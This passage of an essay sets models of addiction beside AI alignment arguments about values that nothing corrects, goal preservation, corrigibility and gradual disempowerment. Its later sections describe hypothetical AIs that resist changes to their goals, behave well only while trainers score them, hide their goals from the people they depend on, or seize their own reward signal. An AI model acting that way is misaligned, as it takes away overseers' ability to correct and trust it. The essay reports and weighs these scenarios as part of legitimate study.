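| 10 | 4.1 | 1.9 |
| 20 | 6.0 | almost 0 |
| 30 | 11.0 | 0 |

The two people have the same tastes and face the same prices. If *q* were 0.4, the good would still be potentially addictive, but both people would drift back to the same steady level. Fisher's runaway selection has a similar threshold.

The example uses a steep discount rate because, in this version of the model, the distance from the tipping point can't grow faster than half the discount rate. A consumer who gave the future full weight would therefore never develop runaway consumption. Becker and Murphy count even steep discounting as rational, so their claim that addiction can be rational is weaker than it sounds.

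Because of the tipping point, a temporary event can also have permanent effects. Stress or peer pressure can raise someone's stock past that point, and he then stays addicted after the pressure ends. Becker and Murphy give the example of soldiers in Vietnam, though they acknowledge that most of the veterans stopped.

The main test of the model is whether people respond to future prices. Someone who ignored the future would respond only to today's price, but a rational addict should cut back as soon as he learns of a later increase, because using less now leaves him with a smaller stock of past consumption when the price rises. Jonathan Gruber and Botond Köszegi (2001) found that American smokers did cut back after states had passed a cigarette tax but before it took effect. Passing the test is weak evidence for the model, however. Gruber and Köszegi also showed that a smoker who looks ahead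 but lacks self-control would cut back early too, and when Christopher Auld and Paul Grootendorst (2004) applied the usual statistical test to milk, the results implied that milk was rationally addictive.

Regret and attempts at self-control raise harder objections. Many addicts say they want to stop, and some join Alcoholics Anonymous or enrol in a course to make themselves stop. Someone carrying out a consistent plan would not need to do this. Becker and Murphy answer a related objection, that their addicts ought to be happy, by pointing out that people often become addicted after a death or a divorce and would be even unhappier without the drug. This explains why addicts are unhappy, but not why some want to restrict their own choices.

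Hyperbolic discounting accounts for it better. Redish (2021), in *Addiction from a Computational Perspective*, explains that people and animals discount this way, so that a reward *r* delayed by *d* days is worth *r*/(1 + *kd*). If *k* = 1, a cigarette is worth 10 and abstaining brings a benefit worth 15 a day later, a smoker with the cigarette in her hand compares 10 with 7.5 and smokes. Ten days beforehand, she compares 0.9 with 1.25 and would rather abstain. She can expect to change her mind, so it makes sense for her to commit herself early.

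### Wanting without liking

In 1993 the psychologists Terry Robinson and Kent Berridge separated two things that Becker and Murphy's model treats as one, wanting a reward and enjoying it. *The Incentive-Sensitization Theory of Addiction 30 Years On* (Robinson and Berridge, 2024) traces the idea to experiments on rats' facial reactions to taste. A rat licks its lips at a sweet taste and gapes at a bitter one, much as a human infant does. Researchers destroyed 98–99% of the dopamine in the parts of rats' brains that deal with reward. The rats no longer ate, drank or pursued anything voluntarily, but they still licked their lips when researchers put sugar solution in their mouths. When researchers instead stimulated the dopamine system, rats pursued food harder but did not seem to like it more.

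Robinson and Berridge call the pull "wanting", in quotation marks because it need not be conscious. In their theory, repeated bouts of drug use make the dopamine system of vulnerable individuals react more and more strongly to the drug and to cues for it. This sensitization lasts months or years after the last dose. Wanting therefore grows, while liking stays the same or declines.

Zhang, Berridge and colleagues (2009), in *A Neural Computational Model of Incentive Salience*, put the idea into an equation that combines what an animal has learned with the present state of its brain. In its simplest form:

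pull of a cue = κ × *r* + γ × *V*

Here *r* is the reward the animal has learned to expect from the cue, *V* is the value of what follows and γ is a discount for delay. The factor κ is 1 when the animal is in the same state as when it learned about the cue, below 1 when it is sated and above 1 when it is hungrier or sensitized. If *r* is 1 and nothing of value follows, doubling κ immediately doubles the cue's pull, with no new learning or change in pleasure.

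Satiety normally reduces wanting by lowering κ, but sensitization weakens this effect for the drug. Sensitized reactions often appear only in places the user associates with the drug. Flight attendants who smoke typically feel no craving during a long flight until it is nearly over. The influence of surroundings may partly explain why moving home helped so many veterans.

The theory's main test is whether people who become addicted come to want a drug more without liking it more. In a ten-year study of drinkers that Robinson and Berridge cite, those who developed alcohol use disorder reported wanting alcohol more over time, while their liking for it remained high and stable. Treatment for Parkinson's disease provides evidence closer to an experiment. Up to 45% of patients on drugs that directly stimulate dopamine receptors develop strong new urges, sometimes for gambling, shopping or sex,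 although unmedicated patients are less prone to addictions than other people.

Critics objected that sensitization disappeared in rats with long daily access to cocaine, the animals that seemed most addicted. Later experiments found it when researchers waited 30 days after the last dose, which suggests that tolerance had hidden it. This answers the objection but also makes the theory harder to refute, since a negative result soon after drug use is now only weak evidence against it. Robinson and Berridge think that many users never become sensitized and can stop when they choose.

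The distinction between wanting and liking affects whether the result of a runaway counts as a preference. Wanting guides choices, so it is a preference, though a peculiar one. In one of Fischman's studies, experienced cocaine users could press one button for a very low dose of cocaine or another for salt water. They insisted that both were worthless and that they were pressing them equally, but they pressed the cocaine button more. In another experiment, researchers stimulated a rat's amygdala whenever it met a rod that gave painful shocks. The rat repeatedly returned to touch the rod and climbed over a barrier to reach it. When researchers paired the same stimulation with either sugar or cocaine, rats ignored the other one.

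It would be strange to say that the rat valued being shocked, since a pull that comes and goes with a cue depends too much on the situation to be a value. Wanting could take over most of a person's behaviour without changing her values, and her regret would then accurately reflect them. An observer who saw only her choices couldn't tell this apart from a real change in what she cares about.

### A prediction error that learning cannot cancel

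In 2004 the neuroscientist David Redish argued in *Addiction as a Computational Process Gone Awry* that addiction arises from a fault in learning. His model starts from temporal-difference learning, a method computer scientists use to train agents. The agent keeps an estimate, *V*, of the reward an action will bring. If the outcome is better than expected, the difference is a positive prediction error and the estimate rises, until it matches the outcome, the error is zero and learning stops. The method seems to describe dopamine cells well, since they fire in response to a surprising reward but not to an expected one.

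Cocaine raises dopamine chemically, whether or not the reward was a surprise. Redish represented this by an extra amount, *D*, that learning can't cancel. For an action that leads straight to the drug, ignoring delay:

error = the larger of (*R* − *V* + *D*) and *D*

new *V* = *V* + η × error

*R* is the ordinary reward and η is the learning rate. Redish's simulations used *R* = 1 and *D* = 0.025, so the extra signal was a fortieth of the reward. With η = 0.5 and a starting estimate of zero, the first dose gives an error of 1.025 and raises *V* to 0.51. The second gives an error of 0.51 and raises *V* to 0.77. The table continues the sequence and compares it with food, for which *D* is zero.

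| Times received | Learned value of food | Learned value of drug |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.50 | 0.51 |
| 2 | 0.75 | 0.77 |
| 3 | 0.88 | 0.90 |
| 6 | 0.98 | 1.01 |
| 100 | 1.00 | 2.18 |
| 1,000 | 1.00 | 13.43 |

For the first few doses the two are almost indistinguishable. Once the drug's value passes 1, every dose adds 0.0125, without limit. This growth continues because the second half of the error rule keeps the error from falling below *D*. If the error were simply *R* − *V* + *D*, the drug would be only slightly overvalued, because its value would settle at 1.025.

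The value of taking the drug grows by a constant amount per dose, but the doses come faster because the agent chooses more valuable actions more often. The agent can still choose an alternative reward if it is large enough. Redish predicted that the alternative would need to be larger as the user gained experience, and that payments for abstinence would therefore work best early on. In his simulations, a rising cost reduced drug taking only about half as steeply as it reduced the pursuit of natural rewards.

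Redish thought it highly unlikely that values grow without limit, because the brain compensates for repeated drug exposure. In a variant of the model, he reduced the effectiveness of dopamine by 1% with each dose. All values then stayed finite, and the results were otherwise similar. In the worked example, this change would limit the uncancelled signal to adding no more than 1.25 in total. Compulsion in his model therefore requires only that a value keep rising for long enough, not that it become infinite.

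The sharpest test used an effect called blocking. If a tone already predicts food, and an experimenter then presents the tone and a light together before the food, an animal learns little about the light. The tone has made the food fully expected, so there is no prediction error to learn from. Cocaine should always produce an error, so the animal should learn about the light too. Leigh Panlilio and colleagues (2007) tested this with cocaine in rats but found ordinary blocking.

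Redish's model also failed a second test. Marks and colleagues (2010) trained rats on two levers that gave equal doses of cocaine, then removed one and reduced the dose on the other. In the model, the remaining lever should keep gaining value with every dose, even a small one, but the rats' behaviour did not fit this.

The model gained some support when Jaffe and colleagues (2014) looked at individual rats. By Redish's account, every rat showed blocking with food, and most also showed it with nicotine, but the rats that responded most strongly to nicotine did not, as the model predicts. Redish now suggests that the model may describe only the animals that become addicted. This fits the minority of rats that persisted in the punishment experiments, but nobody knows whether the rats that persist despite punishment are the same ones that fail to show blocking with nicotine. If the model applies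 only to a subgroup, there also needs to be a way to identify that subgroup in advance.

Neuroscience News' *How Cocaine Rewires Brain’s Reward System* describes research in which people with cocaine addiction had weaker prediction-error signals than others. The research measured their response to rewards in a task, not to cocaine, so the weaker signals are compatible with a surge from the drug. The result suggests that addiction impairs learning about other rewards, which would narrow a person's choices even if the drug's value stayed constant.

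### Reward as the closing of a deficit

In the models so far, rewards come from outside and satiation plays a limited part. Keramati and Gutkin (2014), in *Homeostatic reinforcement learning for integrating reward collection and physiological stability*, built it into the definition of reward. The body has set points for quantities such as blood glucose and temperature, and an animal's drive, *D*, measures how far it is from them:

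*D* = (Σ |set point − current level|^*n*)^(1/*m*)

reward = *D* before the outcome − *D* after it

The sum runs over all the regulated quantities, and *n* and *m* determine how steeply drive rises with the size of a deficit. If *n* = 4 and *m* = 2, an animal that is 5 units short of food and lacks nothing else has a drive of 25. One unit of food lowers the drive to 16, which gives a reward of 9. The next four units give rewards of 7, 5, 3 and 1, and a sixth would take the animal past its set point and give a reward of −1.

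With more than one need, the same rule spreads behaviour out. If the animal is 5 units short of both food and water, the first unit of either is worth about 5.7. After one unit of food, a second is worth about 3.1 and a unit of water about 7.1, so the animal goes to drink. No outside correction is necessary. (Later experiments gave language models balancing tasks of this kind.)

Keramati and Gutkin proved that an animal that maximizes this reward also keeps its body as close as possible to its set points, provided it discounts the future. Without discounting, it could drift far from a set point and return at any later time without losing reward, because the total would depend only on where it started and finished. Discounting therefore keeps this agent stable, although it drives the runaway in Becker and Murphy's model.

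Addiction then becomes a fault in the set point. *Cocaine addiction as a homeostatic reinforcement learning disorder* (Keramati, Durand and colleagues, 2017) assumes that cocaine quickly raises some internal quantity, perhaps the background level of dopamine, and that each dose also raises its set point a little. Days without the drug bring the set point back down. Keeping the quantity at a higher set point takes more cocaine, because the body clears the drug faster at higher concentrations, and the extra cocaine raises the set point further. The model limits this loop by giving the set point a maximum.

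This explains an experiment that the other models have trouble explaining. Rats with one hour of access to cocaine a day kept their intake low and steady, while rats with six hours a day gradually increased theirs to 200% above that of the one-hour group. In the simulation, the set point recovers during the 23 hours after a one-hour session, but not during the 18 hours after a six-hour session. The tipping point is about three hours of access a day. When the researchers cut the simulated rats' access from six hours to one, intake declined gradually, as it had in real rats, although five weeks were not enough for a full recovery.

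The model also accounts for how rats regulate their intake. When given larger doses, they take fewer of them, so the total stays about the same. They seem to be maintaining a level, rather than wanting the drug more with every dose. But a rat can come to take much more cocaine without preferring it to everything else. The rats in Bordeaux whose intake had escalated still chose saccharin over cocaine.

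### Trials of GLP-1 drugs

If a weak or disturbed satiety signal sustains addiction, strengthening such a signal should help. After a meal, the gut releases GLP-1, a hormone that makes people feel full. Semaglutide, sold as Ozempic and Wegovy, imitates it. Öz (2026) reports in *Ozempic-Like Drugs Could Have a Surprising Effect on Alcohol Cravings* that some people who take such drugs hardly want a drink they would normally enjoy.

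The trials so far support a more limited effect. Christian Hendershot and colleagues (2025) randomly assigned 48 adults with alcohol use disorder, none of them seeking treatment, to nine weeks of semaglutide or a placebo. The semaglutide group drank on about as many days as the placebo group, but had fewer drinks on each of those days.

Hedrih (2026), in *Semaglutide might reduce how much people with alcohol use disorder drink*, describes much the same pattern among people seeking treatment. The trial did not meet its main goal, and semaglutide did not eliminate cravings measured in the laboratory. Participants drank as often as before, but they had fewer heavy drinking days and fewer alcohol-related problems. CU Anschutz's *Can Oral Semaglutide Reduce Alcohol Use?* (2026) also reports fewer heavy drinking days in a trial of oral semaglutide. The two reports may describe the same trial, so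 they don't count as a replication.

A satiety signal ends a meal without preventing the next one, so one would expect it to make people drink less at a time but just as often. Nausea, a common side effect of GLP-1 drugs, could produce the same pattern. The drugs also act on the brain's dopamine system, so a success would also be consistent with Robinson and Berridge's theory.

Several other trials found no benefit. Mette Klausen and colleagues (2022) gave 127 people with alcohol use disorder either exenatide, an older GLP-1 drug, or a placebo for 26 weeks. Heavy drinking fell about equally in both groups, though an exploratory analysis suggested a benefit in patients with obesity. Sophia Lengsfeld and colleagues (2023) tested dulaglutide, another GLP-1 drug, alongside standard treatment in 255 smokers, and it did not help more of them quit. Gustavo Angarita and colleagues (2021) gave 13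 people with cocaine use disorder exenatide shortly before offering them cocaine in a laboratory, and they took as much as after a placebo. One dose in 13 people doesn't rule out a benefit from longer treatment, but the smoking trial was large enough to count against a general effect on addiction.

Marshall (2026) reports in *UK study to look at semaglutide for alcohol addiction and obesity* that researchers at the University of Plymouth and elsewhere will test whether semaglutide reduces alcohol cravings as well as weight.

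### What a runaway requires in each model

| Model | What grows | What normally limits it | What has to go wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rational addiction | The stock of past use | Price and expected harm | The harm is too small or too distant to offset the pull |
| Incentive sensitization | The reaction to drug cues | Satiety, and places without cues | The cue keeps its pull despite satiety |
| Redish's learning model | The learned value of the drug | The error reaches zero once the reward is expected | The drug keeps the error above zero |
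| Homeostatic learning | The set point | The deficit closes, and the set point recovers between doses | The time between doses is too short |

Rational addiction is the only one of the four models in which the runaway depends mainly on the outside world, through prices and consequences. In the other three, something inside the agent has to change, although surroundings can still slow or hide the process. The models therefore imply different treatments. Higher prices should work for Becker and Murphy's addict, avoiding cues for Robinson and Berridge's, and a long enough break for Keramati's. In Redish's model, a rival reward has to keep pace with the drug's rising value. After 1,000 doses in the worked example, the rival would have to be 13 times as valuable as the original reward.

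Redish now treats these as different faults that can lead to the same behaviour, so the right treatment depends on which fault a person has. He also argues that an animal can value the same reward in more than one way at once. Rats that choose saccharin over cocaine will still press a lever more times for cocaine than for saccharin when only one of the two is available. He suggests that repeated pressing relies on a habit system, while choosing between two levers relies on a planning system, and that the two systems value cocaine differently. If so, the rat may have no single preference between the two rewards.

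The homeostatic model also suggests that satiation can become a weaker check, even though an agent carries it everywhere. Keramati's rats still stop when the deficit closes, but drug use has moved the point at which that happens.

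## The argument that nothing corrects an AI's values, from 2008

In each of the models of addiction, something normally keeps desire in check. Since 2008, some researchers in AI alignment have argued that a sufficiently capable AI would have no equivalent check on its values. They made the argument long before today's language models existed, and it rests more on reasoning than on experiments. It has three premises:

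1. A false belief leads to wrong predictions. The agent's plans then fail by its own standards, which gives it a reason to correct the belief.
2. A wrong or narrow value need not make anything fail. An agent that cares only about paperclips and fills a warehouse with them has succeeded by its own standards, so it has no reason to start caring about anything else.
3. Any remaining pressure on its values comes from outside, as costs or as other people's objections, and a more capable agent can avoid or remove more of it.

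Eliezer Yudkowsky, who founded the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), stated the first two premises in a passage that the philosopher Joe Carlsmith quotes in *An even deeper atheism* (2024). Yudkowsky wrote that when an agent has a wrong belief, "reality hits back at your wrong predictions". He argued that reality does not correct a goal in this way when the goal matches the trainers' wishes in the cases they test but differs from them elsewhere. Rob Bensinger, also of MIRI, restated this in 2023, writing that reality "bites back" against false beliefs but not against wrong preferences.

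A researcher at Goodfire, a company that studies the inner workings of AI models, gave two examples in 2026. Suppose flawed training data has taught a model that the answers to problems with logarithms almost always begin with the digit 2. When the model later writes code to simulate a suspension bridge in a storm, the results are wrong, and it can trace the error to the logarithm. Now suppose flawed data has taught it to value making people dependent on it, as well as being kind to them. It may notice the first desire, but no simulation fails because of it. Whether the model tries to remove that desire depends on its other desires, and it could just as well decide to remove the kindness.

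These premises take away the restoring forces, but they don't supply a loop. In the two-option model, they set the outside influence *a* to zero and leave open the value of *g*, the strength of self-reinforcement. If *g* is also zero, the agent's choices stay exactly as they were, and an AI that began with broad values would keep them. Discussions of the argument often run together three different outcomes:

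- Wrong values from the start: an AI could care about a great many things, none of them good for people.
- Value change: an AI could swap one interest for another and remain as broad as before.
- Narrowing: one of an AI's values could crowd out the rest.

Without correction, any of these could last, but only narrowing can be runaway amplification. A broader range of values isn't necessarily better. An AI that wanted only to make people smile, by force if necessary, would add to the variety of values in the world.

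### Fragile values

Much of the worry is about values that are slightly wrong at the start. In 2009 Yudkowsky argued that human value is fragile: an AI could have nearly all of it, lack one component, and still produce a future worth almost nothing. His main example was boredom. A mind without it might find the single best experience and replay it forever. *In Praise of Boredom* places boredom alongside sympathy and consciousness at the top of the list of things whose loss would remove most of the future's value. Yudkowsky noted that human boredom is selective, since nobody wants to get bored with breathing.

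An AI would presumably have some use for variety, because an agent that never tries anything new misses better options. But Yudkowsky argued that most such agents would explore only as much as was efficient. If an agent has a million choices to make and tries each of 100 options 100 times before settling on the best, it spends 1% of its choices exploring and the other 99% repeating the same option.

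Critics replied that exploration remains useful in a changing world. One pointed out that animals that suffer from boredom, such as parrots and dogs, tend to be long-lived and to depend on learning, while spiders and sea urchins lead monotonous lives without apparent trouble. On this view, continued competition would keep favouring minds that dislike repetition. But an AI that explores in order to make more paperclips has narrow values despite its broad behaviour, and it would stop exploring once exploring no longer helped.

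The closest thing to a formal argument for fragility that Carlsmith has found is extremal Goodhart, named after the economist Charles Goodhart. Even if an AI's values and human values agree over a familiar range of options, they may disagree over the much larger range that a powerful optimizer searches. The optimizer takes the option that scores highest by its own values, and for people that option could be no better than one picked at random. Carlsmith points out that the argument needs a much fuller account of when and why the values stop agreeing.

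How good an outcome is can depend heavily on how the things people value combine. In a made-up example, an AI divides 100 units of resources among five things that people care about. Under a lenient standard, the result is worth the sum of the square roots of the five amounts, so plenty of one thing partly makes up for a lack of another. Under a strict standard, it is worth their geometric mean, which is zero if any of the five is missing. The table shows the results for four AIs as percentages of the best possible.

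| What the AI maximizes | What it does | Lenient standard | Strict standard |
|---|---|---|---|
| The square roots of all five amounts | Gives 20 units to each | 100% | 100% |
| The same, but ignoring one of the five | Gives 25 units to each of the other four | 89% | 0% |
| The same, but giving one of the five a tenth of the normal weight | Gives that one 0.25 units and the others about 25 each | 92% | 50% |
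| The plain total, with one of the five weighted 1% more than the others | Gives all 100 units to that one | 45% | 0% |

An AI that leaves out one human value destroys everything of value only if human values follow something like the strict standard. Even then, a tenth of the normal concern for the missing item is enough to preserve half the value. The AI in the last row cares about all five things almost equally, but it has no satiation, so a 1% difference in weight leads it to give everything to one of them, which is peak selection.

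Carlsmith has made similar points without the arithmetic. Fragility doesn't apply to an AI that wants to make at least one paperclip, which leaves the rest of the universe free for other uses. An AI that gets 99% of what it wants from a small share of resources has much less reason to seize the rest, and even a little concern for other people's values could make a large difference. He also thinks the paperclip example biases the discussion. Developers train AI systems to be helpful, harmless and honest, and it is much less clear how hard a system would have to optimize a slightly odd idea of honesty before the results became disastrous.

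His other objection is that the argument proves too much. It applies however small the difference in values is, so it should apply between people as well. Two utilitarians with slightly different ideas of the best kind of pleasure would each regard the other's perfect future as nearly worthless. At the extreme, the argument implies that each person should trust only herself, and only at this moment, since reading a book could change her values. Neither Carlsmith nor Yudkowsky accepts that conclusion. Carlsmith suggests that if people's differences matter less than the theory implies, the reasons may carry over to AI. One possible reason is that people's selfish wants become satisfied at some point and leave room for wider concerns. He asks whether an AI's values could be made to level off in the same way.

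### Training and the understanding of values

During training, the second premise is false. Developers score a model's behaviour and adjust the model accordingly, which pushes against the wrong preferences. Bensinger's critics raised this objection immediately, arguing that if half the training examples reward good conduct, training corrects the model's preferences as much as its factual beliefs.

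Bensinger replied with an example in which developers want an AI to maximize the amount of diamond in the universe. If the AI instead wants to calculate digits of pi, but believes making diamond will help it do so, it scores as well as an AI with the intended goal. Learning one video game tends to make an AI better at others, but it doesn't make the AI care more about diamond. An AI that has learned half the goal, such as a liking for carbon, is under no extra pressure to learn the other half.

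One critic disputed the last point, arguing that a model that has learned never to lie will lose marks when it tells the truth to a murderer looking for his victim, so training will teach it the exception too. This is a fair reply where trainers can tell good behaviour from bad, but it doesn't help with the AI that secretly prefers pi, which behaves perfectly while the trainers are scoring it. Training is also environmental pushback, which lasts only as long as someone keeps supplying it.

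Beren Millidge, an AI researcher, goes further in *Alignment Likely Generalizes Further Than Capabilities* (2024). He expects a model's grasp of human values to hold up in new situations better than its practical abilities do. His reasons are:

- Reward models, which score another model's outputs, are often small additions to a larger model and are comparatively easy to train.
- An AI that is unsure whether an outcome is good can simply assume that it is bad, whereas an AI that is unsure how to act has to explore.
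- Judging is generally easier than doing, as checking a proof is easier than finding one.
- Most human problems come from not knowing what one wants or being unable to get it, and few come from mistaking a bad situation for a good one.
- Young children know what they want long before they can bring it about.

He adds that people discuss their values constantly, so a language model has plenty of material to learn them from.

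Most of this is evidence about what a model believes, which is separate from how it acts. A model that can tell what people value has a true belief about people, and this is consistent with the first premise, that beliefs get corrected. Better beliefs can improve actions when developers use a reward model to train the model that acts, because a reward model with better judgement provides better training. But Millidge acknowledges that an acting model much more powerful than its reward model could find and exploit the reward model's mistakes if nothing restrained it. He thinks much of the remaining work is to give powerful agents homeostatic values, which would restore satiation to the design.

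Steven Byrnes, another alignment researcher, argued in 2025 that the models of the time could not settle this dispute. Optimists say that a robustly obedient AI will stay obedient in many new situations. Pessimists doubt that it would stay obedient once it began to learn indefinitely by itself, revising its ideas and discovering new options. Researchers have since begun to measure drift in AI agents that run for long periods.

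### Goal preservation and competition

An agent has to judge any change to its goals by the goals it has now. A paperclip maximizer can predict that it would make fewer paperclips if it cared about something else, so it would refuse the change. Omohundro (2008) argued in *The basic AI drives* that almost all advanced AI systems would protect their goals from modification for this kind of reason, and would also protect their measures of success from corruption.

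If this is right, it counts against runaway amplification, because an AI with broad values that foresaw itself becoming obsessed with one of them would try to prevent that. But an AI whose values had already narrowed would have the same motive to keep them narrow, so goal preservation would not help restore their earlier breadth.

Omohundro allowed that some exceptional systems would want to change their goals. For example, an AI that expects blackmail might adopt an overwhelming aversion to giving in and make sure potential blackmailers know about it, so that they have no reason to threaten it.

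Wanting to keep its values is also not enough unless the agent can notice a change in them, understand the cause and stop it. In Redish's model of addiction, the user never decides to value the drug more, and in the two-option model the early narrowing is easy to miss. An AI with perfect insight into its own learning could catch the narrowing early, but Omohundro's argument doesn't guarantee such insight.

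Competition could shape an AI's values even if the AI tried to protect them. Many alignment researchers assume this influence will end once AI systems can pass their goals on exactly to their successors. An agent could then behave as competitively as any rival, gather resources and pursue its own aims later.

Sceptics reply that making sure a successor has the right values takes time and effort, so agents that care less about passing on their exact values may spread faster. For example, some influential countries founded colonies that later broke away. One sceptic puts the chance that competition will shape values indefinitely at over 30%. Such competition would make a universe full of paperclips less likely, because an AI that insisted on one fixed goal would be at a disadvantage.

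This is a serious objection to the third premise, but correction by competition would not necessarily preserve the values people care about, because competition favours values that help their holders spread. The same sceptic guesses that a future run by competing AI systems would be worth about a tenth of one in which humans stayed in control. A single AI that had defeated its rivals would face much less of this pressure, although its own parts or copies might still compete.

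### A basin of attraction

The second premise assumes that an agent's values are fixed ends. Designers could instead build an AI that treats its values as its best guess about what people want. A mistake in its values would then be a false belief, which evidence could correct.

Paul Christiano, an alignment researcher, has argued for building corrigible AI, meaning AI that helps people correct it. *A broad basin of attraction around human values?*, by the computer scientist Wei Dai, quotes his reasoning. An AI may have only an approximate idea of its overseer's preferences, but it can still know that the overseer would want that approximation to improve. The AI will therefore try to improve it, and to build successors that share the overseer's actual preferences rather than its own mistaken version of them. Many different starting points lead to the same place, as a marble released anywhere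 inside a bowl rolls to the bottom. *Requirements for a Basin of Attraction to Alignment*, by Roger Dearnaley, makes a related claim that value learning, by design, converges on human values if it starts close enough.

Wei Dai objects that the overseer may be wrong about his own values. He may give too much weight to the ideology of his time, avoid arguments against his moral beliefs, or prefer advisers who tell him he is right. He may also agree to new experiences or changes to his mind without understanding their effects. An AI that followed him faithfully would inherit these errors. A good outcome would also require a basin of attraction around the values people ought to reach, and nobody has shown that one exists. If one does, it would help other approaches to alignment as much as Christiano's.

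One reply is that the basin could be wide in some directions and narrow in others. People are less likely to be mistaken about general principles of good reasoning than about particular moral questions, and they can see which principles work in practice. An AI that worked out values roughly as careful people do might therefore remove mistakes faster than it introduced them. Wei Dai doubted that humanity would be careful enough. He estimated, generously, that the equivalent of three people were working full time on the relevant philosophical questions.

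The basin is the best answer to the claim that values can't be corrected, because it gives the AI a standard outside itself. But it relies on people to correct the AI, and they would have to keep doing so while the AI was changing the world around them.

### When human values change

Dearnaley has since described what could go wrong even with an aligned AI. Human values have so far changed within limits set partly by biology. A superintelligent AI could produce highly persuasive media tailored to each person, drugs that adjust particular desires, devices that connect to the brain, and heritable genetic changes. The AI does what people want, and its actions affect what they want next. Dearnaley compares this to programming a self-driving car to go wherever a weather vane mounted on its front points.

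A system like this could settle, swing back and forth between fashions, wander indefinitely, or run away, as when people compete to be holier than one another. Dearnaley puts the chance that human values end up unrecognizable at roughly 50%, and asks whether some anchor or restoring force could prevent this.

A simple calculation shows why agreement between people and AI would not be enough to stop their values drifting. If human values and the AI's values are two points on a line, and each moves a tenth of the way towards the other at every step, the gap between them shrinks by a fifth each time but their midpoint does not move. If random disturbances also shift the midpoint by about one unit per step, nothing brings it back, and after 100 steps it will typically be about 10 units from where it began. If something also pulls both points a twentieth of the way towards a fixed anchor at every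 step, the typical distance levels off at about three units. An auditor who checked only whether the AI agreed with people would see no difference between the two cases.

Commenters on Dearnaley's argument replied that a superintelligent AI would foresee all this. One said that an aligned AI would know that people are often unsure what they want, and would not simply go along with whatever they currently asked for. Another suggested that, at a minimum, such an AI could cure many diseases, improve the world by today's standards, set up a system to prevent anyone from building another superintelligence, and switch itself off.

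The second commenter also distinguished values that people hold for their own sake from those that depend on facts. Someone who learns that members of a despised group are much like himself may start to care about them without any change in his deepest values. The commenter wanted an AI to fix those deepest values in place as soon as it could. Dearnaley answered that people do not divide their values so neatly. He compared an AI that ignored later changes in what people wanted to a company still selling the styles of 50 years ago.

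An AI with foresight could predict the drift, but whether it should prevent the drift depends on whose wishes it serves. If it serves the people of today, it has a fixed standard, but it also preserves their mistakes. An AI that serves whoever is alive at the time has no fixed standard, and could foresee the whole path and still follow it. Its designers have to choose one of these or find something in between.

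A commenter on *A broad basin of attraction around human values?* suggested a compromise. He imagined people and an AI reaching, by steps that everyone approved, a future in which people stimulate the pleasure centres of their own brains all day. They would not object, so the AI would receive no correction. He proposed steering away from changes that would leave people unable to survive as hunter-gatherers. The main attraction of this test is that it doesn't depend on what anyone wants at the time. He meant it only as an occasional tie-breaker, since he thought that turning people into maximizers of their own reproduction would be nearly as bad as building a paperclip maximizer.

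Most of these cases concern value change in general rather than narrowing specifically. People whose values drift may end up with interests as varied as ours, though we would not recognize those interests. The people who stimulate their own brains are the clearest case of narrowing because, like Olds's rats, they would get a reward that does little to satiate them.

### Institutions that no longer need people

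People could also lose their influence without any change in their values. *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) argues that economies, states and cultures serve human interests partly because people steer them deliberately, by voting, striking or choosing what to buy. It argues that these systems also depend on human work and thought, so they cannot neglect people entirely and keep functioning.

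Consumer spending makes up about 70% of the US economy, and payments for labour have made up around 60% for over a century. Someone can buy a cup of coffee because she is paid for useful work, as are the farmers, drivers and baristas who supply it. If AI systems took over most work, less money would go to workers, and businesses would have less reason to produce what workers want. A government funded mainly by taxes on AI companies would have less reason to represent its citizens.

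Companies that replaced people with AI could use their growing wealth to influence laws and public opinion, making further replacement easier. Companies that kept close human oversight would lose business to those that did not. Kulveit and colleagues think this process could happen gradually, without any AI system plotting to take control, and that aligning each system with its designers' intentions would not be enough to prevent it.

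Kulveit and colleagues acknowledge that past institutions needed people and still committed atrocities, so dependence on people is a weak protection against cruelty. It does limit how badly a system can treat people, because one that fails to meet basic human needs eventually collapses. Nobody has seen a society without that limit, so the claim that it is the main protection remains a conjecture. It is also only indirectly related to the breadth of values, since an economy of AI systems could pursue a wide range of goals, few of which mattered to people.

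### The addict analogy

Mir-Montazeri and Kirchner, in *Drug addicts and deceptively aligned agents*, offer addiction as a real example of the single-minded agent in these arguments. Mir-Montazeri describes patients she treated as a psychiatric doctor. One composite case, Dave, began using drugs at 14 and later became homeless. He would return to his family in tears, ask for a bed, and disappear a few days later with their money and anything he could carry.

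Theorists expect agents with very different final goals to pursue some of the same means, such as acquiring resources and preserving their current goals. A well-known list names five of these means, and Mir-Montazeri and Kirchner find three of them in people with addictions. Drug users preserve their goal largely without planning, as they spend more time with one another and less with people who might persuade them to stop. They don't try to improve their own reasoning, which is also on the list.

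The analogy also shows how environmental pushback can fail. Dave's family would have withheld shelter if they had believed he would keep using drugs, so he had a reason to convince them that he had changed. Their objections affected what he told them but not his drug use. An AI that depends on people who disapprove of its goals could have the same reason to hide those goals.

The single-minded agent is, however, a misleading description of addiction in general. Most of the rats in the choice experiments gave up cocaine for a good alternative, and most of the soldiers addicted in Vietnam recovered once they were home. The treatments that Mir-Montazeri and Kirchner discuss also depend on the patient still having other values. In motivational interviewing, a patient picks cards with words such as "love" or "honesty" and explains why they matter to him, in the hope that he will see how they conflict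 with his drug use. An AI that had never valued anything except paperclips would have no other values for this exercise to draw on.

The most important difference is that heavy drug use tends to weaken a person's mind and body, which limits the harm he can do and makes it harder for him to keep getting the drug. Mir-Montazeri and Kirchner call this a negative feedback loop and note that AI has nothing like it by default. A commenter added that feedback could have the opposite effect in AI. If developers reward an AI for solving difficult problems, pursuing reward makes it more capable, and therefore better at getting reward and avoiding interference.

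That holds only while the AI has to earn its reward. An AI that took control of its own reward signal could give itself the maximum reward without solving anything, and would then need new abilities only to defend the signal. In a footnote, Mir-Montazeri and Kirchner raise the possibility of giving an AI less computing power the more reward it has accumulated, which would recreate the addict's decline on purpose.

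## The theory of preference amplification in recommender systems, from 2019

The alignment arguments concerned machines that did not yet exist, but recommender systems were already choosing much of what people watched and read. From 2019, researchers wrote equations for how such a system and its user change each other.

In each round of the loop, a video service recommends something, the user watches or skips it, the service updates its estimate of her taste, and her taste shifts too. The service is therefore estimating a taste that its own recommendations keep changing. If her taste were fixed, this would be ordinary learning, and the estimate would approach her taste and stay there.

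In *Degenerate Feedback Loops in Recommender Systems*, Jiang, Chiappa and colleagues (2019) distinguished two effects that people often treat as one. They use "filter bubble" for the narrowing of what the system shows, and "echo chamber" for the strengthening of a user's interest or dislike through repeated exposure. Either can happen without the other. A viewer shown only crime dramas may keep her other tastes, and a reader who gets a random mix of articles may still grow fonder of football each time she reads about it.

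### Weak and strong degeneracy

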